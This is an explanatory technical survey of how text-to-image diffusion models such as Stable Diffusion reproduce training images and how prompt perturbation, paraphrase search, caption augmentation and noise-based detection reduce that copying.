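# Reducing Memorisation in Text-to-Image Models by Changing the Prompt, the Text Embedding or the Cross-Attention

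## How a prompt can make an image model reproduce a training image

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They learn to do this from very large collections of captioned images, and most of their output matches no single training image. For some prompts, however, a model reproduces a particular training image, or a recognisable part of one, closely enough to count as a copy. This ability is usually called memorisation, and a prompt that makes the model produce such a copy is called a memorised prompt. The copied image may be a copyrighted photograph or a portrait of a private person, and the user normally gets no warning.

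Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, in particular versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Stability AI and its academic partners released the model in 2022. Anyone can download it, and its training images come from LAION, a public index of billions of image–caption pairs from the web, so researchers could check outputs against the training data directly. Three families of methods reduce copying during generation without changing the trained model. They do this by inserting random words or numbers into the prompt, adjusting the prompt's numerical form by optimisation, or changing how much weight each part of the prompt gets in the model's cross-attention.

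### From prompt to picture

The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, can make Stable Diffusion return a near-exact copy of a photograph of her. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) takes this example from earlier work.

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It adds a beginning token before them and an end token after them, then fills the remaining positions with padding tokens until the sequence is 77 long. It drops any tokens that don't fit. If the name is four tokens long, 71 of the 77 positions hold padding. Version 1.4 uses the end token as padding, whereas version 2.1 uses a different token (Kim and No, 2026, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*). Random token addition and random number addition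 change the prompt at this stage, before any network has processed it.

A text encoder then converts every position into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The 77 vectors in order make up the text embedding:

$$[\,v^{\text{begin}},\; v_1, \dots, v_n,\; v^{\text{end}},\; v^{\text{pad}}_1, \dots, v^{\text{pad}}_m\,], \qquad n + m + 2 = 77.$$

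The encoder is causal, meaning that each position's vector depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The beginning vector therefore contains nothing about the prompt. The end token and the padding come after everything else, so their vectors can carry information from the whole prompt, which is why Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) call them summary tokens in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*. CLIP's training compared only the end vector with images, but Stable Diffusion passes on all 77 vectors, including the many that were never directly trained to represent anything. Embedding optimisation adjusts these vectors directly instead of choosing words, so it can reach embeddings that no wording would produce.

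The picture itself starts as random noise. To save computation the model works on a latent, a smaller array of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. At each step $t$, counting down from $T$ (often 50), a network called a U-Net takes the current noisy latent $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, $\epsilon$. Removing that noise gives an estimate of the finished latent, in the notation of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*:

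$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon.$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ rises on a fixed schedule from near 0 at the start, when the latent is almost pure noise, to 1 at the end. The right-hand equation mixes the estimate with a smaller amount of noise, and the result is the input to the next step. Early steps determine the image's layout, and later steps add the detail.

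The text reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

$Q$ holds one query vector for each location in the image's internal representation. $K$ and $V$ hold a key vector and a value vector for each of the 77 token positions, which the layer computes from the text embedding with learned matrices. The product $QK^T$ gives a score for every pairing of an image location with a token position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax turns the 77 scores at each location into positive weights that sum to 1, and the location receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the prompt "Two dogs playing on the grass", an example from Ren and colleagues, some parts of the picture draw mainly on "dogs"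 and others on "grass". Stable Diffusion does this in 16 layers, each with several parallel sets of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ called heads. Attention rescaling changes the scores or the weights so that tokens linked to copying contribute less, without changing the prompt or its embedding.

One more operation strengthens the influence of the text. At every step the sampler runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt's embedding $e_p$ and once with the embedding of an empty prompt $e_\emptyset$, and combines the two predictions:

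$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big).$$

In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise both with and without the prompt. The difference between these two predictions, called the text-conditional noise prediction, is multiplied by a scale $s$ and added to the prediction made without the prompt. Because $s$ is greater than 1, commonly 7.5, the prompt changes the combined prediction more than it would without guidance.

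For an ordinary prompt, the image depends heavily on the starting noise. Wen and colleagues note that images generated from different prompts with the same starting noise often share a layout and colour scheme. A memorised prompt, however, produces the same image from almost any starting noise. The text must therefore influence sampling strongly enough to override the noise, and the text-conditional noise prediction does tend to be larger for memorised prompts.

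Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, work out how guidance turns that pull into a copy. At the start the latent is pure noise, so without a prompt the best available estimate of the finished latent is close to $\mu$, the average of all the training latents. With a prompt whose training image $x^*$ the model has fitted very closely, the estimate can already be close to $x^*$. Guidance combines the two into roughly

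$$\mu + s\,(x^* - \mu),$$

so whatever distinguishes that one image from the average enters the next latent magnified $s$ times. The empty-prompt prediction at the next step receives no text, but it does receive this latent, and so the prompt's influence reaches it indirectly. At the last step the remaining error is

$$x_0 - x^* = (\hat{x}_p - x^*) + (s-1)(\hat{x}_p - \hat{x}_\emptyset),$$

where $\hat{x}_p$ and $\hat{x}_\emptyset$ are the estimates with and without the prompt. Once both estimates sit at the training image, the two terms vanish and the copy comes out clean in spite of the earlier overshoot.

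The proofs assume that the network minimises squared prediction error, which a real network only approximates. However, Kim and colleagues measured the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For memorised prompts, the with-prompt estimate approaches the training image within the first few steps, while for the other prompts they tested, it moves further away.

### What counts as a copy

The standard test material comes from *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023), which used this early convergence to look for copies. After one denoising step, a memorised prompt often gives a recognisable picture with sharp edges, while an ordinary prompt gives a blur. Webster ran one step of Stable Diffusion 1 on each caption of the two million most duplicated images in LAION and kept the 30,000 captions for which the model altered the starting noise most. Further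 screening and comparison with the training images reduced these to 500 candidate prompts. A similar search on Stable Diffusion 2 gave another 500.

Webster distinguished the copies by what they match. In a matching verbatim, the output is almost pixel for pixel the training image whose caption served as the prompt. A retrieval verbatim is just as exact, but the image it matches had a different caption in the training data. In a template verbatim, most of the picture matches a training image while some fixed region varies. The typical case is a shop photograph of a furnished room in which everything stays the same except the colour of the carpet. To detect it, Webster had to mask out the varying region before comparing. Kim and colleagues give the number of prompts under each label:

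| Label | What the output matches | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching verbatim | The training image that belongs to the prompt | 86 | 4 |
| Retrieval verbatim | A training image with another caption | 30 | 0 |
| Template verbatim | A training image, apart from a fixed region | 229 | 215 |
| None | No confirmed copy | 155 | 281 |

In what follows, verbatim memorisation covers the matching and retrieval cases together, and template memorisation covers the rest.

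Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually treat all 500 candidates as memorised prompts, although only 345 are labelled, while experiments on version 2.0 usually use only the 219 labelled prompts. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) observe in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that almost all of these 219 are template cases and that most are for photographs of flooring products. Results on version 2.0 therefore mainly show how a method performs on flooring images. For this reason, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests verbatim copying only on version 1.4.

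The 500 "memorised prompts" also vary more than that name suggests. Wen and colleagues describe them as prompts whose outputs score above 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, for similarity to the memorised image. Kim and colleagues generated 20 images for each of the 446 prompts whose training image they could still obtain, and only 135 prompts produced even one image that scored above 0.7 against the paired training image. The labels explain much of the gap. A retrieval copy matches an image other than the paired one, a template copy can score lower because part of it varies, and 155 prompts never had a confirmed copy. Kim and No add that some candidates produce copies only from particular starting noise and that others produce badly degraded pictures. Their experiments use the 86 matching prompts plus 372 others that consistently reproduced one image in ten attempts.

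Other papers select and classify the prompts differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) drops the prompts whose training images have gone offline, which leaves 454 for version 1.4 and 202 for version 2.0. *Finding NeMo* (2024) classes a prompt as verbatim if the best of ten outputs scores above 0.7 and as template otherwise, which puts the unconfirmed prompts in the template group. Two papers that both report an average over "Webster's prompts" may therefore have used rather different sets of prompts, and an average over all 500 includes prompts that led to little copying even before any mitigation.

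*MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) is a benchmark with a larger collection of prompts, 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2. Webster's approach needs the training captions, but LAION had become inaccessible, so Hong and colleagues instead searched for prompts with a large text-conditional noise prediction, replacing one word at a time with suggestions from a language model. They then looked for the resulting pictures on the web with a reverse image search and checked the matches by eye.

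### Measuring copying and its side effects

The usual measure of copying is the SSCD score. SSCD is a network for copy detection, trained to recognise an image after changes such as a shift in colour. It assigns each image a vector, and the score of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Hong and colleagues state the resulting definition of memorisation formally: an output $x$ counts as a copy at threshold $\tau$ if the training set contains an image $x_{\text{train}}$ with

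$$\text{SSCD}(x, x_{\text{train}}) > \tau.$$

Researchers commonly set $\tau$ at 0.5, above which two images tend to share at least an object, or at 0.7 for near-identity. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), which introduced SSCD to this field, acknowledges that the similarity needed for replication is subjective, and Majhi and Bagchi object that a threshold alone provides no error rate. Researchers testing mitigation methods usually compare each generated image only with the training image paired with its prompt, so a low score rules out a copy of that image but not of another one.

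A method could get an SSCD score of zero by producing useless images, so researchers also report measures of quality. The CLIP score measures prompt alignment as the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. Stable Diffusion's outputs tend to score around 0.3, and differences between methods often appear only in the second decimal place.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. It uses a standard recognition network to extract features from every image, then measures the distance between the two distributions of features, so lower is better. FID reflects variety as well as realism. Ren and colleagues found that it improved when they suppressed copying, which they attributed to more diverse outputs, since template copies resemble one another. ImageReward is a model trained on people's rankings of images for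 the same prompt. Its score estimates how much a person would like an image as a response to the prompt, and higher is better.

### How often copying happens

Webster's prompts show that copying occurs, but they came from a search for copies, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would get one. The best-known estimate comes from Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts drawn at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by real users, and compared them with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, had an SSCD score above 0.5 with at least one training image.

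The figure is probably too low. About 60% of the training images were outside the comparison, and the search could miss matches among the rest. The figure also includes some false matches, because two images with a simple texture can score above 0.5 when neither derives from the other. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the rate a likely underestimate, but they do not say what share of the 1,200 were false matches. About one in a hundred is a fair reading for that model at that threshold, but the size of the error in either direction is unknown.

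Some of the matches would have surprised the user. For example, the prompt "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm" produced an image that closely matched a training image whose caption describes colourful orchids.

More recently, Yarkoni and colleagues found template copies without using any training captions. They collected 108 short product phrases from online shops, such as "unisex t-shirt" and "beach towel", added a simple description such as "floral" or "blue" before each one, and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one template copy, and the team identified 67 distinct templates. With the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt", one model generated the face of a real person, presumably because shops had used the same photograph of that person to show many shirts.

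They also looked for these phrases in two collections of real prompts and found them in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, under 0.2% of each. They selected 35 short prompts from these and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 gave template copies. This high proportion applies to prompts chosen for containing a suspect phrase, and they say that the true prevalence remains to be established. The 1.2% estimate may largely miss this kind of copying, because when they compared the standard similarity measures with human judgements, the measures often failed to detect copies that people could see. They also obtained template copies from newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, though to a lesser extent.

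### Why intervene during generation

The obvious remedy is to remove duplicate images from the training data, since images that occur many times are the most likely to be memorised. Stability AI did this before training Stable Diffusion 2. In Webster's lists, matching cases fall from 86 to 4 between the two versions, while template cases fall only from 229 to 215. The lists come from separate searches, so the comparison is not strictly before-and-after, but the pattern fits Webster's explanation that template images have few exact duplicates, because each differs from the others in one region, and so a filter that compares whole images misses them. Print-on-demand shops produce thousands of such images by laying each new design over the same product photograph.

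De-duplication may not be the only reason verbatim copying fell. The text encoder also changed between the versions, and Kim and No attribute much of the improvement to the new padding. Somepalli and colleagues found copies in version 2.1 despite the cleaned data, and they argue that highly specific captions also matter because they act as keys to stored images. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety evaluation of multimodal models, ranks Stable Diffusion 2 highest for memorisation among the image models it covers. This ranking does not contradict the fall in near-exact copies, because its measures include the similarity of CLIP embeddings, which can be high for two different pictures of the same subject.

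Retraining is costly, and its benefits at full scale are uncertain. Hong and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had tested a training-time remedy on a large text-to-image model trained from scratch. Existing trials used small models or fine-tuned a large one on a small set of images. Retraining also wouldn't fix the old model, which people have already downloaded and built upon. Webster extracted 71 exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion 1, and the same prompts produced 73 from OpenJourney and 90 from RealisticVision, two popular models derived from it.

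Blocking prompts does not help much. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they led to pictures resembling a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues report that other wordings still produced such pictures. A provider could compare every output with the training set, but it would need access to the whole set and would have to search it for every picture. A method that acts during generation needs neither the training images nor a new model, and an operator can add it to an existing system.

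Someone who types "Ann Graham Lotz" wants a picture of that woman, but the tokens that specify her also lead the model to the stored photograph. Weakening their influence makes both the copy and a recognisable portrait less likely. An ideal method would prevent the copy and still give a new picture of the right person. Hong and colleagues tested the methods available in 2024 and found that all of them made the image match the prompt less closely.

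## Inserting random words and numbers into the prompt

Random token addition and random number addition insert a few random words or numbers into the prompt, which takes almost no extra time. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 1.753 seconds per image with four added tokens and 1.744 seconds without.

Inserting random words and numbers is based on an argument by Somepalli and colleagues that highly specific captions act as keys to stored images. If they are right, a small change to the prompt may be enough to stop the model from reproducing the image.

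### Captions as keys to stored images

To test the role of captions, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using four kinds of caption. The first was "An image" for every photograph, and the second named the photograph's class. The third was a description of each photograph generated by BLIP, a captioning network, and the fourth gave each photograph its own sequence of six random tokens. Each fine-tuned model then generated 4,000 images from the captions it had trained on.

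All four fine-tuned models copied more than the original Stable Diffusion 2.1. The single fixed caption led to the least copying and the BLIP captions to the most. The random captions were at least as distinctive as the BLIP captions but led to less copying, so distinctiveness alone does not explain the difference. A caption seems to trigger the most copying when it is distinctive and also describes the image. Training the text encoder too, instead of leaving it frozen, increased copying for every kind of caption, and most of all for the BLIP and random ones.

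The BLIP model also had the best FID, 17.7 against 39.8 to 47.4 for the other three. FID here compares the generated images with the training photographs, so a model could improve its score by reproducing them.

A second experiment separated the effect of repeating images from that of repeating captions. The researchers made some images several times more likely to come up during training, and paired each one either with the same caption every time or with captions drawn from a set of 20 that BLIP had generated for it. As the images came up more often, copying rose with identical captions but fell with varied ones, although with varied captions FID became moderately worse at high levels of duplication.

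Varied captions increased copying in the first experiment and reduced it in the second because the captions varied in different ways. In the first, captions differed from image to image, so each caption identified a particular image. In the second, each image had many captions, so the model was less likely to tie it to any one of them.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows a similar pattern without any fine-tuning. Somepalli and colleagues searched 8 million LAION entries and found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images. They then gave the model 40 captions from each group. It copied images only from groups whose captions also resembled one another.

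In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models with Generalized Caption*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea by making captions less specific. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 10,000 LAION captions, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. For example, "2-Ton Multi-Directional Roller Head Pipe Welding Stands" became "Pipe welding stands in action". Copying, measured with Somepalli and colleagues' similarity measure, fell from 0.662 with the original captions to 0.529 with more general ones and 0.449 with captions of about five words. FID was almost the same with the original captions (17.39) as with the shortest ones (17.41).

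### Four ways to disturb the prompt

These results suggest changing captions during training or, once a model is trained, changing the prompt so that it no longer matches the memorised caption. Somepalli and colleagues tried four ways of changing the prompt. The table shows each one applied to "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", a memorised prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The random-token example is theirs, and the number and repetition examples are illustrations based on their methods.

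| Method | Procedure during generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random token replacement or addition | With probability 0.1, replace words with random ones or add a random word at a random place; four passes | Living in polaris the Light atrix with Ann Graham ancy Lotz turban |
| Random number addition | With probability 0.4, insert a number between 0 and 10⁶ at a random place; four passes | Living in 48213 the Light with Ann Graham 730156 Lotz |
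| Caption word repetition | With probability 0.4, copy a word from the prompt to a random place; four passes | Living in the Light Graham with Ann Graham Lotz Living |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the text embedding once | The words stay the same, but their vectors change |

The last method works on the text embedding $e$ instead of the words:

$$e' = e + 0.1\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

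Every entry of every vector therefore shifts by a small random amount, typically about 0.1.

The random words come from the tokeniser's vocabulary, which includes pieces of words, so fragments such as "atrix" and "ancy" appear. Because the encoder is causal, an inserted token changes only the vectors after it, including those of the end token and the padding. Kim and No argue that the end token's vector absorbs much of a trigger token's influence. An insertion can therefore weaken the effect of the trigger words without changing the words themselves.

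Random numbers were meant to change the prompt's meaning less than random words do. A word such as "turban" names something the model can draw, so a turban may well appear in the picture. A number such as 45460 has no obvious visual meaning. One published example turns "Mothers influence on her young hippo" into "Mothers 45460 influence on her 44791 young 32450 50192 hippo", which still describes a hippo and adds no other object to draw.

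The published settings don't fully specify how strong the changes were. If each pass inserts a number with probability 0.4, four passes insert 1.6 numbers on average and leave about 13% of prompts unchanged. For random tokens, Somepalli and colleagues do not say whether the probability of 0.1 applies to a whole pass or to each word. If it applies to a whole pass, about two-thirds of prompts would stay unchanged, but all five of their example prompts contain exactly four insertions, which would almost never happen at that rate. Later researchers avoid this ambiguity by inserting a fixed number of tokens. Wen and colleagues tried between one and eight, and Huang and colleagues used four.

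### How much copying fell

Somepalli and colleagues measured the effect on versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images. The table gives their results for the hardest case, in which some images appeared five times as often as others and always with the same caption. A CLIP score of 30 in the table corresponds to 0.30 on the scale used above.

| Change during generation | 95th-percentile similarity | Reduction | CLIP score | FID |
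|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | | 30.62 | 16.94 |
| Random tokens | 0.555 | 16% | 29.69 | 17.75 |
| Random numbers | 0.568 | 14% | 29.74 | 17.35 |
| Word repetition | 0.602 | 9% | 30.13 | 16.84 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.639 | 4% | 30.42 | 17.36 |

The similarity figures are not averages. For each generated image, the researchers took the SSCD score of its closest match in the training set, and they reported the value that 95% of the images stay below:

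$$R = Q_{0.95}\Big\{\max_{x \in \text{training set}} \text{SSCD}(x_{\text{gen}}, x)\Big\}.$$

They chose this measure because most outputs are not copies, and an average would hide the few that are. A value of 0.555 means that one image in twenty scores above 0.555. All four methods therefore left more than 5% of images above 0.5, the usual threshold for copying. The percentages in the table are reductions in the 95th-percentile score, so a 16% reduction does not mean 16% fewer copies.

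Results were better when the repeated images had varied captions. The figure then fell from 0.576 to 0.489 with random tokens and to 0.497 with random numbers, just below the threshold. Without any duplication, it fell from 0.638 to 0.524 with random tokens and to 0.556 with random numbers.

In the hardest case, the methods that reduced copying most also reduced the CLIP score most. Similarity fell by 0.11 to 0.12 for each point of CLIP score lost, with every method. This suggests that the amount of disturbance matters more than its kind. There is also little support for the idea that numbers are less harmful than words, because numbers reduced copying slightly less and left the CLIP score only 0.05 points higher. The losses are small, about 3% of the score for random tokens, and Somepalli and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal. But the CLIP score is a coarse measure,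 and an unwanted turban in the image may hardly affect it.

Training on several captions per image worked better than inserting random words and numbers into the prompt during generation. With 20 BLIP captions per image plus the original, similarity fell to 0.470 and the CLIP score only to 30.03, which is about three times as much reduction in copying for each point of CLIP score lost. Random token changes during training did not help, as similarity was 0.669 with them and 0.663 without. A likely reason is that a caption with one or two random words still identifies the image, so the model can learn to ignore those words. A model trained without them has not learned to ignore them when they appear in a prompt during generation.

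These numbers come from small fine-tuned models that were trained on each image about 160 times on average. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, Somepalli and colleagues show only a handful of example pictures, all from one random seed. They advise users to test the methods on their own application first.

Gaussian noise may have done so little because it was weak. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPAN*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with noise of different strengths, up to 25 times the original 0.1. Copying fell as the noise grew. FID first worsened, then improved until the strength reached about 1.7, then worsened again. Their method uses this strength but adds the noise to each token's vector only with probability $P$, which leaves some of the caption intact. With $P = 0.6$, similarity fell from 0.615 to 0.438 while FID improved slightly, from 18.24 to 17.96. Adding noise either to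 all of a caption's vectors or to none gave a worse balance between copying and quality. However, a model that trains with noisy embeddings can adapt to them, so these results do not show that a finished model would tolerate such strong noise.

### Why random changes often miss

Inserting random words or numbers keeps every word of the original prompt in the same order, as in "Living in polaris the Light atrix with Ann Graham ancy Lotz turban". Replacing words can remove a trigger token, but only by chance. If a ten-word prompt has one trigger and the method replaces one word at random, the trigger remains nine times out of ten.

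Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by editing memorised prompts by hand. Changing the two most influential tokens, which they identified automatically, greatly reduced copying, but even extensive changes to less influential tokens did not. In one case, the model still produced the copy after they removed an artist's name. They also found that some triggers are symbols or seemingly trivial words, which a user would be unlikely to suspect.

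Ren and colleagues found similar evidence in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed token embeddings one by one, starting with those that received the least attention. Images from ordinary prompts soon began to change, but images from memorised prompts barely changed even after 60% of the embeddings were removed. The memorised images changed faster than the others only after about 90% were removed. If removing most of the embeddings barely affects the copy, randomly changing a few words will often have little effect too.

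Adding more words raises the chance of preventing the model from copying a training image, but each word can also introduce something the user did not ask for. When Wen and colleagues inserted four random tokens, the method often failed to prevent copying and sometimes added unwanted content. Huang and colleagues point to another weakness in the method, because it changes the prompt only once, before generation starts. In their examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image began to move away from the training image but drifted back towards it in later steps.

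Random insertion also treats all prompts alike. If roughly one ordinary prompt in a hundred leads to a copy, a provider that applies the method to every prompt slightly worsens the results of about 99 for each one it protects. The provider could limit this by first checking whether a prompt is memorised. Somepalli and colleagues instead suggest letting users switch the method on themselves, or applying it only after an output is found to match a known image.

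Researchers still use the method as a baseline, partly because it is easy to implement. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, both from late 2026, include it in their comparisons.

### Searching for a safer paraphrase

A more selective approach is to look for a prompt that means the same thing but does not trigger the copy. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with PRSS, a method named for its two parts, prompt re-anchoring and semantic prompt search.

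PRSS first checks whether the prompt is likely to be memorised. It runs one denoising step and measures the size of the text-conditional noise prediction:

$$m = \lVert \epsilon(x_T, e_p) - \epsilon(x_T, e_\emptyset) \rVert_2.$$

If $m$ is below a chosen threshold $\lambda$, PRSS leaves the user's prompt unchanged and generation continues as normal. Otherwise, it uses GPT-4 to write a natural-sounding paraphrase that is close in meaning, then measures $m$ again. It stops at the first paraphrase for which $m$ is below $\lambda$. If none of 25 attempts succeeds, it uses the paraphrase with the lowest $m$.

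The prompt "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" is known to produce a copy. The search found "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast" as an alternative, which lowered $m$ to 0.78. Optimising the embedding of the original prompt, the method that PRSS builds on, lowered $m$ to 1.15 and produced a picture that matched the user's prompt less well.

Each paraphrase takes about 0.9 seconds and costs about two cents, which Chen, Liu and colleagues call minimal. But a search that uses all 25 attempts would take over 20 seconds and cost about 50 cents, far more than generating the image itself.

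The second part of PRSS, re-anchoring, changes classifier-free guidance. The user's original, memorised prompt takes the place of the empty prompt, and the paraphrase, whose embedding is $e_{\text{alt}}$, takes the place of the user's prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, e_p) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, e_{\text{alt}}) - \epsilon(x_t, e_p)\big) = s\,\epsilon(x_t, e_{\text{alt}}) - (s-1)\,\epsilon(x_t, e_p).$$

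With $s = 7.5$, the paraphrase has a weight of 7.5 and the original prompt a weight of −6.5. Guidance therefore pushes the image away from the memorised picture at every step, which addresses copies that return late in the process. However, guidance amplifies only the differences between the two prompts, and so not the subject of the picture, which they should share.

To limit this effect, PRSS adjusts the strength of re-anchoring as it goes along. It splits the guidance scale into two parts:

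$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, e_p) + s'\big(\epsilon(x_t, e_{\text{alt}}) - \epsilon(x_t, e_p)\big) + (s - s')\big(\epsilon(x_t, e_{\text{alt}}) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big).$$

The formula gives full re-anchoring when $s' = s$ and reduces to ordinary guidance with the paraphrase as the prompt when $s' = 1$. PRSS recalculates $s'$ at every step from the size of the current text-conditional noise prediction, so a larger prediction leads to stronger re-anchoring. The formula needs three noise predictions per step instead of the usual two, which increases the U-Net's computation by about half for the prompts it is applied to.

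Chen, Liu and colleagues tested PRSS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Webster's 500 prompts. They varied $\lambda$ and plotted the average SSCD score against the CLIP score. At every level of copying, images made with PRSS matched the prompt better than those made with embedding optimisation. The advantage was large for prompts that reproduce a whole training image and smaller for those that reproduce only part of one. For partial copies, both components were necessary, because re-anchoring alone reduced copying but lost too much of the prompt's meaning, and the search alone kept the meaning but left more copying.

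The search is likely to work poorly when the trigger is a name, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the name. For example, all 25 of the published GPT-4 paraphrases of "Insights with Laura Powers" contain the name Laura Powers. If the name is the trigger, preventing the copy depends on re-anchoring. In one published example, re-anchoring prevented the copy even though the best paraphrase lowered $m$ only from 7.48 to 6.02.

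PRSS also depends on the initial check. If a memorised prompt stays below the threshold, Stable Diffusion generates the copy as usual. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any method that must first detect memorised prompts.

### Adding image details to captions during training

In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) argue that random insertion during generation weakens the match between prompt and image and does not change what the model stores. Their method, RAPTA, changes the captions during training instead. Like the BLIP experiment, it gives each training image several captions, but it builds them from objects in the picture.

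For each training image, an object detector finds the most prominent objects and assigns each one to a cell of a three-by-three grid. RAPTA then fills in simple templates. If the caption is "Summer sale" and the detector finds a chair at the top left, one variant might be "Summer sale, with a chair in the top-left". CLIP scores how well each variant $v$ matches the image, and training draws one variant at a time with probability

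$$\pi(v) = \frac{\max(S_v, 0)^\gamma}{\sum_u \max(S_u, 0)^\gamma},$$

where $S_v$ is the CLIP similarity between the variant and the image. A larger $\gamma$ favours the variants that match best. The original caption remains one of the options.

| Model | Copy rate | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTA | 2.6 | 23.1 | 8.1 |
| DCR, from Somepalli and colleagues' code | 3.2 | 30.5 | 7.9 |
| LDM-T2I, an earlier latent diffusion model | 5.3 | 33.2 | 10.4 |
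| Stable Diffusion 2.1 base | 7.4 | 27.8 | 8.3 |

RAPTA has the lowest copy rate in this comparison, but its CLIP score is also the lowest, by almost five points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method preserves the match between prompt and image.

The copy rates are also difficult to interpret. Chen, Vice and colleagues measured them with their own copy detector, whose threshold they set using 200 copied and 1,000 non-copied pairs, so the rates are not comparable with results based on SSCD. The table also compares different models rather than one model trained with and without RAPTA, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the captions. They also did not test random insertion, the approach they criticise.

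RAPTA may also reduce copying less than independent captions would, because all of its templates begin with the original caption and add a phrase to it. In Somepalli and colleagues' experiments, adding random words to captions during training left most of the original wording in place and did not reduce copying, whereas entirely new captions reduced it considerably. RAPTA's phrases, unlike random words, describe the image, which may help, but only a comparison on the same model could show whether it does.

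## Optimising the text embedding before generation

Embedding optimisation measures how strongly the text influences the model, then adjusts the text embedding to weaken that influence before generation begins. Random insertion, by contrast, changes a prompt without regard to which parts of it lead to the copy. Wen and colleagues introduced embedding optimisation in 2024, and many later researchers use it as a baseline or build on its measure.

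### Detecting a memorised prompt

The detector relies on the unusually large text-conditional noise prediction with which a memorised prompt overrides the starting noise. Wen and colleagues average its size over the sampling steps:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \epsilon(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) \rVert_2 .$$

A prompt counts as memorised if $d$ is above a threshold $\gamma$. Wen and colleagues write that $d$ should be below the threshold, but this must be a slip, because memorised prompts score higher in their own results. To choose $\gamma$, an operator computes $d$ for a set of ordinary prompts and takes the value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed.

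The sampler already computes both predictions for classifier-free guidance, so the measure adds almost no computation. It also needs no training images and can detect memorisation before the image is generated. Wen and colleagues tested it on Webster's 500 candidate prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and on 2,000 prompts that they assumed were not memorised. The 2,000 prompts came in equal parts from LAION, COCO's photo captions, the prompt-sharing site Lexica and randomly generated strings.

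Using one image and only the first sampling step, the detector reached an AUC of 0.960 in 0.2 seconds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary prompts exceeded it, the detector caught 76% of Webster's candidates. Averaging over the first ten steps raised this to 94% and took 1.9 seconds. The earlier approach, which generated many images from a prompt and checked whether they were alike, caught 53% in 79 seconds with 32 finished images per prompt.

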